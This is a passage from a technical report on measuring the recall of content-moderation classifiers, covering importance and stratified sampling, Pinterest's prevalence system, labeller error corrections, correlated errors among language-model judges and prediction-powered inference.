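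Their Reddit study used the same design on six forums, with a model trained on arguments from a seventh. They calculated that stratifying would require 15–42% fewer labels than random sampling. The reduction was smaller than in the first test, probably in part because the model was scoring comments from forums it wasn't trained on.

Recall was 10% on the politics forum, 13–18% on three others, 41% on another and 84% on the legal advice forum. The intervals are narrow, at 81–86% for legal advice, but they cover only the sampling error in the visible comments. All these recall figures are upper limits, because they count every removed comment as a personal attack. Labelling more visible comments wouldn't show how many of the removed ones were not attacks.

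### Sampling in proportion to a score

Instead of forming groups, an evaluator can give each unflagged message $j$ its own probability $q_j$ of being picked at each draw. After $n$ independent draws, the estimate and its variance are

$$\widehat{FN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{draws}}\frac{y_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{unflagged}}\frac{y_j}{q_j} - FN^2\right).$$

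Survey statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It is right on average for any choice of $q_j$, as long as every harmful message has some chance of being selected. A review queue that takes only the highest-scoring messages breaks this condition. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, explains that such a queue is not a classical probability sample, because the model determines which items anyone sees.

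Making a message's chance of selection proportional to its probability of being harmful, $r_j$, gives exactly the same expected variance as random sampling. Before labelling, the expected value of the sum in the variance formula is the total of $r_j/q_j$. If $q_j$ is $r_j$ divided by the expected number of missed messages, every term equals that number. The terms differ when all messages have the same $q_j$, but their total is the same.

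In the self-harm example, sampling in proportion to the probability of harm would put about 8,000 of the 10,000 draws in the top group. Labellers would see about 320 harmful messages instead of five, but the standard deviation would still be 223. Nearly all the extra harmful messages would come from the group that the evaluator already understands well.

The best choice makes $q_j$ proportional to $\sqrt{r_j}$, so a message 100 times as likely to be harmful is only ten times as likely to be drawn. The best split between two groups followed almost the same rule, with the evaluator sampling the top group about 20 times as heavily as the rest when its messages were about 400 times as likely to be harmful.

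The effective sample size warns an evaluator when the weights have become too uneven. If $a_i$ is the weight of draw $i$, here $1/q_i$, then

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

When all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of draws. In the self-harm example, it is 10,000 for random sampling, about 8,500 for the best split and about 2,000 for sampling in proportion to the probability of harm. The best split has a lower effective sample size than random sampling but gives a better estimate, because effective sample size does not reflect how much harm the sample contains. An evaluator also needs to look at the number of harmful messages found.

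### Sampling for recall and F1

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out the best selection probabilities for estimating F-measures, a family that includes precision, recall and F1. The evaluator now draws from all messages, flagged and unflagged. If $f_i = 1$ for a flagged message and 0 otherwise, the estimate of recall is

$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,y_i/q_i}{\sum_i y_i/q_i}.$$

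Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, gives the full derivation. For large samples, if $R$ is the true recall, the variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j y_j\,(f_j - R)^2/q_j}{(TP + FN)^2},$$

where the sum covers all messages. It is lowest on average when

$$q_j \propto \begin{cases}(1-R)\sqrt{r_j} & \text{if message } j \text{ is flagged,}\\ R\sqrt{r_j} & \text{if it is unflagged.}\end{cases}$$

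The higher the classifier's recall, the more heavily the evaluator should sample unflagged messages, because one missed harmful message then changes the recall estimate more than one caught harmful message does.

When every message is equally likely to be sampled, the variance simplifies to $R(1-R)$ divided by the product of sample size and prevalence. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) use this formula in *Needle in a Haystack* to show why random sampling is impractical for rare categories. For self-harm, sampling 10,000 messages at random would give a standard deviation of 0.16, while sampling the same number with the best probabilities would give about 0.06.

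To estimate F1, the evaluator also has to learn how many flags are wrong, so flagged messages deserve more attention even if they are probably harmless. If $F$ is the true F1, the best probabilities are

$$q_j \propto \begin{cases}\sqrt{r_j(1-F)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-r_j)F^2} & \text{if message } j \text{ is flagged,}\\ \tfrac{1}{2}F\sqrt{r_j} & \text{if it is unflagged.}\end{cases}$$

In the self-harm example, about 12% of the draws would go to the 1,000 flagged messages, 15% to the top 1% of unflagged messages and nearly three-quarters to the rest. Some flagged messages would be drawn more than once, but labellers need to label each only once if they would always give the same message the same label.

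These formulas depend on the quantities the evaluator wants to estimate, so Sawade substitutes the tested classifier's own probabilities. If these probabilities are inaccurate, the evaluator needs more labels, but the estimate still approaches the true value as the sample grows. In a test on a spam filter, where about 5% of emails were spam, fewer than 150 labels chosen this way estimated recall as accurately as 800 chosen at random. However, the filter's true recall was 97.7%, so it missed far less than most of the harm classifiers described earlier.

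### Updating the probabilities as labels arrive

An evaluator who starts with poor guesses can improve them as labels come in. In adaptive importance sampling, as Marchant and Rubinstein describe it, the evaluator labels a small batch, updates the estimated probability of harm for each range of scores, and recalculates the selection probabilities for the next batch. Each labelled message keeps the weight from the batch in which it was drawn. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that, if the weights stay bounded, the estimate approaches the true value and its errors become approximately normally distributed as the number of labels grows.

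In tests on seven datasets, each repeated 1,000 times with 2,000 labels, the method had the lowest or joint lowest error in estimated F1 on six. On a record-matching task with 1,075 negatives for every positive, random sampling's average squared error was at least ten times that of the targeted methods. Random sampling was competitive when the two classes were closer in size. Updating the probabilities added little when the original scores were already accurate.

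The updating is less useful when harm is rare. In the self-harm example, 8,000 labelled messages from the low-scoring group would include fewer than one harmful message on average. After a run of harmless labels, an adaptive method may lower its estimate of harm in the group and sample it less. The evaluator therefore needs a floor, a minimum selection probability that applies to every message regardless of earlier labels.

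Marchant and Rubinstein build a floor into their method. They also suggest mixing the chosen probabilities with random sampling when an evaluator wants to reuse the labels for another measure. If $N$ is the number of messages, the new probability is

$$q_j' = (1-\delta)\,q_j + \frac{\delta}{N}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, every message is at least a tenth as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling, so no label gets more than ten times the weight it would have in a random sample.

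Some methods deliberately exclude low-scoring examples from sampling. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) estimated image classifiers' F1 on categories that each made up at most about one image in 1,000. Their method samples only from the highest-scoring images and widens the range with each batch. It also recalibrates the classifier's scores after every batch, because neural networks' scores for rare categories are often poor guides to the true probabilities. On a collection of more than a million images, fewer than 100 labels per category gave a typical error in F1 of less than 0.1.

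Poms and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may leave out some false negatives, but found that it reduced noise more than it increased bias. For the self-harm classifier, after five batches and about 310 labels, their rule would cover only the 18,000 highest-scoring messages. If the 100 misses in the low-scoring group are scattered evenly, nearly all of them would lie outside that range, and estimated recall would tend towards 0.56 rather than 0.50. Accepting that bias to reduce noise may be reasonable with 300 labels, but would not be with 10,000. The bias would also be larger for a classifier that gives very low scores to unfamiliar kinds of harmful content, such as messages that use new slang.

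### Pinterest's daily measurement

Large platforms already use unequal sampling to measure harmful content. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses it for videos that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year.

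Pinterest wants to know what share of views go to content that breaks a given rule. For each post $j$ that someone viewed that day, the system calculates a sampling weight from its number of views $C_j$ and a risk score $s_j$:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon), \qquad q_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The exponent $\nu$ controls how strongly the sample favours widely viewed posts, and $\gamma$ how strongly it favours risky ones. Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The estimated prevalence is

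$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,y_i/q_i}{\sum_i C_i/q_i}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every viewed post some chance of selection, and posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

A very small floor satisfies the theory but offers little protection. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon$ set to one in a million, as in Pinterest's simulations, a post with a score of 0.5 is about 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular post with a score of 0.0001. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.01 would reduce that ratio to about 50.

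In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of harmful posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in each area, which Dobi and colleagues say is enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5–6.5%. A language model labels the posts, and its mistakes are a separate source of error.

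Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence of harmful content on Pinterest confidential, so they tested the method on a simulated platform where 0.5% of the 300,000 posts were harmful. With 10,000 draws, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the harmful share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of draws.

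At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled posts were harmful, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws, so a few posts with very large weights determined each estimate. This was the worst of the three settings that favour risky posts, but a team that judged its sampling only by the share of labelled posts that were harmful would have picked it.

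The best exponent depends on how the scores relate to the probability of harm. In the simulation, harmless posts had an average score of 0.2 and harmful ones 0.8, and the odds of being harmful were about 80 times higher for a post scoring 0.4 than for one scoring 0.2, so even an exponent of 1 or 2 was a mild adjustment. If the scores had been accurate probabilities of harm, the best exponent under the square-root rule would have been 0.5.

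The researchers also simulated score drift, in which the risk model gradually becomes worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Even with severe drift, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider because the harmful share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. The effective sample size rose slightly, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. Pinterest therefore also monitors how many harmful posts each sample contains. When it replaces the risk model, it checks that the old and new scores lead to similar estimates.

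### Getting recall from a prevalence system

Pinterest's system doesn't measure recall. Suppose a platform has 100 million views in a day, and 40,000 of them are views of 400 harmful posts, so prevalence is 0.04%. The same prevalence is possible with different levels of recall. If users uploaded only those 400 harmful posts, the classifier caught none of them and its recall was 0%. If they uploaded 1,000 and the classifier removed 600 before anyone saw them, its recall was 60%.

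To calculate recall, the platform also needs the number of harmful posts that the classifier removed, which it can estimate by labelling a random sample of removals. It must then count the remaining harm in posts rather than views, which it can do by averaging $y_i/q_i$ over the draws without multiplying by views. This total covers only posts that someone viewed on the day in question, so posts without views need their own sample. A post that stays up for a week would appear in seven daily totals, while its removal would count once.

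Recall is much easier to calculate for a new classifier that the platform is testing but not yet using to remove posts. The platform can run the classifier on the existing sample and divide the weighted number of harmful posts it flags by the weighted number of all harmful posts in the sample. Wei and colleagues suspect that large companies already calculate recall internally by combining prevalence and removals.

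### Using the tested classifier's own score

The most convenient score for choosing a sample is often the one from the classifier under evaluation. Using it doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for unequal selection probabilities as long as all of them are above zero. But an evaluator usually draws only one sample, and the harmful messages that the classifier scores lowest are the least likely to be in it. For example, a coded invitation to self-harm may get the same low score as "good morning".

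Suppose the scores in the self-harm example come from the tested classifier, and the evaluator samples in proportion to the probability of harm. The low-scoring group gets only 2,000 draws, so there is an 82% chance that none of its 100 harmful messages is drawn. True recall is 0.50, but the evaluator would then estimate it at about 0.56, with an apparent 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.58. If one of those messages is drawn, it counts as nearly 500 messages, and estimated recall drops to about 0.36. These errors average out over repeated samples, but most evaluators would report a recall that is too high and an interval that is too narrow.

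Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Sawade warns that if a classifier's own probabilities imply almost no errors, some examples become so unlikely to be drawn that the estimated error rate is strongly biased in practice. The remedy is to set a minimum for the assumed error rate, which keeps every example's chance of being drawn reasonably high.

A sample designed around one classifier can also be a poor test of another. Poms and colleagues found that reusing labels chosen for one image model at most doubled the average squared error for the other two, but all three models had been trained for the same task on the same labelled images. If a platform uses the old classifier's scores to draw its sample, harmful messages that only the new classifier recognises will be among the least likely to be selected. The platform could instead group the messages on which the two classifiers disagree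 and sample that group heavily.

Messages that users reported can form another group. In an earlier example, users reported 200 messages that the classifier didn't flag, and 25 of them were harmful. An evaluator can label all 200 and count each one once, which adds no sampling error and avoids treating reported messages as typical of unreported ones.

Using a tenth of the draws for random sampling protects against a bad score with little loss of precision. In the self-harm example, the standard deviation stays at about 119 for the best split and falls from 223 to 190 for sampling in proportion to the probability of harm.

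## When the people or models doing the labelling make mistakes

The sampling methods described so far assume that the labeller is always right. When harm is rare, even a very accurate labeller can make an estimate of recall badly wrong. The estimate will be too low if the labeller marks harmless messages as harmful, and too high if the labeller misses the same harmful messages as the classifier.

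### A false positive rate of one in a thousand

A labeller has two error rates. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful messages that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless messages that it marks as harmful. If the true prevalence is $\theta$, then

$$\text{measured prevalence} = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages contains about five that encourage self-harm. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% marks an average of 4.5 of those five as harmful, plus about ten of the 9,995 harmless ones. More than two-thirds of the messages it marks as harmful are therefore harmless, even though it labels about 99.9% of the sample correctly. The evaluator counts an average of 14.5 harmful messages instead of five, and estimates that the classifier missed about 1,450 messages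 instead of 500. Even if every flagged message has the right label, estimated recall is 0.26 instead of 0.50.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured prevalence} - f}{s - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which first appeared in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the self-harm sample, the correction gives (0.00145 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0005. This is the true rate, and using it brings estimated recall back to 0.50.

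It is hard to measure $f$ precisely enough. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues describe an East African health study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. But the false positive rate came from one wrong result among 32 people without HIV. With no wrong results, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative.

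A harm evaluator needs far more than 32 harmless examples. If people check 10,000 harmless messages and find that the labeller wrongly marked ten as harmful, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The correction puts recall at 0.32 at the low end of that interval and gives a negative number of missed messages at the high end.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

The same arithmetic applies to some widely reported figures on chatbot use. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of conversation:

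| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A false positive rate of one message in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania even if there were no true cases. OpenAI doesn't publish its detection system's error rates alongside these figures, so readers can't correct the figures for those errors. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also says that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives.

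The figure for suicidal users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Dividing the second by the first therefore wouldn't show how many such messages each of these users sends.

### People overlook what they rarely see

Human labellers tend to make the opposite mistake. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

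Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly raised the miss rate at 10% prevalence. If each labeller independently recognises a harmful example with probability $p$, a majority of three recognises it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. This is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half, so adding labellers to a majority vote helps only if each is more likely than not to recognise the example.

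The 51.1% shouldn't be applied to moderation, because the students weren't trained moderators and were labelling blood cells rather than messages. But in the running example, only one in 2,000 unflagged messages encourages self-harm, which is much rarer than one in ten. If labellers missed half of those messages but judged the flagged ones correctly, estimated recall would be 0.67 instead of 0.50.

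One way to reduce misses is to show labellers more harmful examples. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells in the practice images, on which labellers got feedback, from 20% to 50%. The share in the unlabelled images stayed at 20%. Labellers missed fewer cancerous cells after this change, and also when they were asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. Mixing flagged messages in with unflagged ones should also help, because labellers would see more harmful messages.

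### Language models as labellers

Language models are attractive labellers because they are cheap, don't get tired and spare people from reading disturbing material. Pinterest, which relies on one for its daily measurements, reports cutting its labelling costs by more than 90%. A platform could use a model to fill in many of the labels that users and moderators never supplied.

But the labels depend heavily on the instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different criteria for the same set of online comments. It found 91% of the comments with offensive wording but only 25% of those in which the commenter intended harm. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 found 83% of the texts containing methods that a reader could imitate, while Gemini found 43%. However, Qwen's overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 97% for Gemini. The reference labels are rough, but that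 alone is unlikely to account for differences this large.

Including more of the policy in the prompt can also change both error rates. In tests by Dobi and colleagues, including the full policy document raised GPT-5.4's recall by 10 percentage points and its false positive rate by 5. The test examples were probably harder than ordinary posts, so the false positive rate may rise less on a random sample of unflagged content. But even a hundredth of the 5-point increase would add five false positives per 10,000 messages, which equals the rate of harmful messages in the self-harm sample.

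A model can also change without its users being told. In May 2022, while Wu and Resnick (2024) were using Google's Perspective API to score comments for toxicity in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, the API began giving many comments much lower scores. Anyone counting comments above a fixed threshold would have recorded a sudden drop in toxicity. A platform can avoid some of these errors by using a fixed version of a model and testing it against a set of hand-labelled messages whenever the version changes.

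### Mistakes that the labeller and the classifier share

If the labeller overlooks the same messages as the classifier, measured recall is too high. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of the 1,000 self-harm messages, so its true recall is 0.50, and a labeller with no false positives finds 700 of the 1,000. If the labeller's misses are unrelated to the classifier's, the labeller finds 350 of the flagged messages and 350 of the unflagged ones, and measured recall is also 0.50. But if all 300 of the labeller's misses are coded messages that the classifier missed too, the labeller finds all 500 flagged messages and 200 unflagged ones, and measured recall is 0.71.

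This is the $a/b$ error from the earlier odds formula, with the labeller's sensitivity on flagged and unflagged messages replacing the propensities. As with a single propensity, dividing both counts by the overall sensitivity of 0.7 leaves their ratio unchanged, so it does not correct the error. The evaluator would need to know the labeller's sensitivity on harmful messages that the classifier missed, which are the hardest examples to find.

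There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with reference labels. They express the information in a panel of $n$ judges as an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For ten judges built from five open-weight models, the correlation was 0.21, so the panel carried as much information as about 3.5 independent judges.

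Stronger models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a general set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and their average accuracy was 71%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

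Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built for making decisions, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The paper acknowledges that some of these may be cases where human raters disagreed rather than errors. Hossain and colleagues had more success combining strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. However, on the general comparisons, a majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of the three strongest models (91.5% against 93.3%).

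If people review only the examples on which models disagree, they miss the mistakes that all the models share. Mo and colleagues labelled GuardZoo this way, so nobody would have caught a mistake that all three of their models made. Checking whether models contradict themselves has a similar limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared mistake leaves no contradiction to find if it is internally consistent.

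### The argument over relevance judgments

Search researchers have debated these questions at length, because a model that can judge whether a document is relevant to a query could replace the assessors who label TREC's pools. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani and Craswell, 2025) released 42 sets of model-generated relevance labels from eight teams so that others could study how different prompts and models affect the labels.

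Model labels usually put search systems in much the same order as human labels do, which is the case for using them. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites research in which language models' labels correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than crowdworkers'. It also cites model-based and human-based rankings with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more, which means that they agree on the order of at least 90% of pairs. The developers of UMBRELA, a widely used labelling tool, concluded that its judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform.

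*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that judging relevance and ranking documents are the same task. If a language model is good at judging relevance, a search engine can use it to rank results, and the same model will then rate those results highly. One team deliberately submitted results built this way to a TREC evaluation. The paper also argues that search engines exist to serve people, so only people can provide the gold standard for usefulness.

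*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) supports the first part of this objection. It turned models designed for ranking into judges and found that most of what researchers knew about them as rankers still held. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) treats model labels as a noisy and possibly biased signal that can reduce human work but not replace it.

That middle position seems right for harm classifiers. Ranking systems is easier than measuring their recall, because a labeller that overcounts harm by the same amount for every system can still put them in the right order. Circularity is also a practical risk in moderation, since developers can train a guard on labels from the same model that later evaluates it.

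### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels. For the self-harm classifier, it would work as follows:

1. A model labels all 999,000 unflagged messages and marks about 1,448 as harmful (450 correctly and 998 wrongly).
2. People label a random 10,000 of those messages without seeing the model's answers. On average they find five harmful ones, while the model marked 14.5 of the same 10,000.
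3. The model therefore overcounts by 9.5 per 10,000 messages, or about 948 in total. Subtracting this from 1,448 leaves an estimate of 500 missed messages.

If $z_i = 1$ when the model marks message $i$ as harmful, $y_i$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of messages and $n$ is the number that people labelled, the estimated rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{hand-labelled}} (y_i - z_i).$$

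The estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, as long as the human labels are right and the hand-labelled messages are a random sample. Mistakes that both models share don't bias it either, because the human labellers also find harm that both models missed.

But the estimate isn't necessarily more precise than one based on human labels alone. In the example, five of the 10,000 human labels are positive on average, while the model and the people disagree on about 10.5 messages. The average difference between the model's labels and the human labels is therefore noisier than the average human label.

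A tuned version reduces the model's influence by multiplying its labels by a number $\lambda$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable $\lambda$ guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone. If the model is useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that evaluators then need as many human labels as they would without the model.

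Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. The first four rows below apply their formulas to the self-harm example, with 10,000 human labels throughout:

| Method | Standard deviation of estimated number missed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 223 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 359 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 324 |
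| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 190 |
| People check every message the model marked and a random sample of the rest | 76 |

Tuning reduces the variance by 28%. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.31, which is also the share of the model's marks that are right. In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$ from about five harmful examples, so the gain would be less certain.

Tuning reduces the variance more when the harm is more common. With the same model, the reduction would be 58% for harassment, where the human sample would contain about 20 harmful messages, but only 3% for trafficking, where the sample would contain 0.4 on average. If 10% of messages were harmful, the reduction would be 88%, which is as good as having eight times as many human labels.

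The last row of the table is stratified sampling with the model's label as the score. People check all 1,448 marked messages and use their remaining 8,552 labels on a random sample of the others. For a rare harm this is a much better use of the model, because it removes all the false positives. The evaluator still doesn't know how many harmful messages both models missed, which here is 50. There is a 65% chance that none of the 50 appears in the sample. The evaluator would then estimate recall at 0.53, and should add that, by the rule of three, the rest could contain up to 350 more harmful messages.

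*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why people need to check the unmarked messages too. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its false positive rate was below 1% in every group of postings, so a check of the postings it marked would have been reassuring. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, mostly those whose long postings mentioned remote work only once. A labeller could similarly miss a threat in the middle of a long conversation. If the model in the self-harm example missed 55% of the harm, the standard deviation in the last row would rise from 76 to about 177.

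### Carrying a calibration to new data

Hand-labelling a new sample every week is expensive, so platforms may want to reuse last month's labels. Wu and Resnick divide this reuse into two steps. Calibration uses human labels to estimate how a model's scores relate to true harm in one set of messages. Extrapolation then applies that relationship to new messages without new human labels, which requires assuming that something has stayed the same between the two sets.

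One possible assumption is that the calibration curve is stable, meaning that a message with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. The other is that harmful and harmless messages each keep the same distribution of scores, though the proportion of harmful messages may have changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on the second assumption when it is applied with old error rates.

Suppose the model's marks on unflagged messages double from 14.5 to 29 per 10,000, while the classifier still catches 500 harmful messages. If the calibration curve is stable, 31% of the marks are still correct, so the classifier missed about 950 harmful messages and its recall is 0.34. If the error rates are stable instead, false positives still account for ten of the 29 marks, so almost all the new marks are correct. The classifier then missed about 2,100 harmful messages, and its recall is 0.19.

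Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier, changing the data in a different way each time:

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
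| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. A wrong assumption put the strong classifier off by a few percentage points and made the weak one useless.

They then used about 3,500 hand-labelled comments from August 2021 to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. The choice of assumption changed the estimates far more than sampling error did. Late in the year, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other.

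The change in the Perspective API offered a partial test. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled comments with the new version and fitted a new calibration curve. Estimates that assumed a stable curve then changed little in May 2022, while those that assumed stable score distributions fell sharply. A sudden, lasting drop in toxicity on all three platforms is unlikely, so the stable curve was probably the better assumption for these data. That assumption could still fail when estimating harm if, for example, a harmless joke that resembles a threat became popular.

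Reusing error rates is riskier when comparing two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a language model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. A platform comparing an old and a new harm classifier should therefore check the labeller separately on the messages each classifier leaves unflagged.

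### When there is no agreed answer

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but sometimes those labels are wrong. Farahat reread postings that the model seemed to have wrongly marked as remote and found that 86% did describe remote jobs. In those cases, the employer's entry was wrong. Careful rechecking can fix mistakes like these, but it can't settle cases where informed people read the same message differently.

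Experts have such disagreements too. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether chatbot responses in serious mental health situations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Because they were judging the responses, this figure doesn't measure how reliably clinicians recognise that a user is in crisis. Annotators in the Bluesky audit also disagreed, although they only had to decide whether each post was harmful.

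Suppose three annotators judge every message in the running example for encouragement of self-harm. The classifier flags 1,000 messages, and the evaluator has to decide how many annotators must agree before a message counts as harmful:

| Counts as harmful if | Harmful messages | Flagged and harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 400 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| At least two agree | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
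| At least one says so | 2,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The numbers are fictitious, but each row is calculated correctly for its definition. Labelling more messages wouldn't bring the three recalls closer together. A stricter definition raises recall here because the classifier is better at catching clear cases, and lowers precision because fewer of its flags count as right. A platform that changed its rule from "at least two" to "all three" could report a large improvement in recall without changing the classifier. Publishing the individual judgments, or at least the results under each rule, would let readers notice this.

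## Harm types that have no labels at all

If a kind of harm has a propensity of zero, no example of it ever gets a label. Weighting can't correct for this, because there are no labelled examples to weight. An evaluator first has to discover that the harm exists, and most ways of discovering it don't show how common it is.

### Why weighting fails at zero

If a type of harm has no chance of being labelled, its propensity is zero. Dividing the share of labelled messages by the propensity is then zero divided by zero, so the labels are consistent with any amount of that harm. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves a similar result for recommendation systems. If the old system never recommended certain items, a weighted estimate for a new system leaves out the entire value of recommending them.

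A very small propensity is almost as bad. Statisticians normally require propensities to stay above some fixed minimum, as *Models for the Propensity Score that Contemplate the Positivity Assumption* (2017) notes. Suppose each of the 50 trafficking messages in the running example had a one in 1,000 chance of being labelled. In 95% of weeks, none would be labelled and the estimate would be zero. In nearly all the other weeks, one would be labelled and the estimate would be 1,000.

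Pooled recall also leaves out harm types that have no labels, which can make the classifier look better than it is. If trafficking had no labels, pooled recall in the running example would rise from 0.770 to 0.773. If self-harm had none instead, pooled recall would rise to 0.797, because the classifier is worse at self-harm than at harassment. The error can be much larger for a common harm. Suppose another 5,000 messages a week promote illegal gambling to children, the policy doesn't mention this, and the classifier flags none of them. Reported recall would still be 0.77, but true recall would be 0.53.

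### Three ways for harm to go unlabelled

A kind of harm can have no labels for three reasons:

- It is a category in the platform's policy, but nobody has labelled an example.
- It is a subtype of a category that has plenty of labels for other subtypes.
- It isn't in the policy.

A category with no labels is the easiest to notice because its row in the results table is blank. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* reports that OpenAI's researchers struggled to find public datasets for self-harm and very graphic violence when they started work on the company's 2022 classifier. Experiments on missing labels may leave out categories with no labels. For example, when Schultheis and colleagues deleted labels from standard datasets, they used only categories with a minimum number of examples so that no category would lose all its labels.

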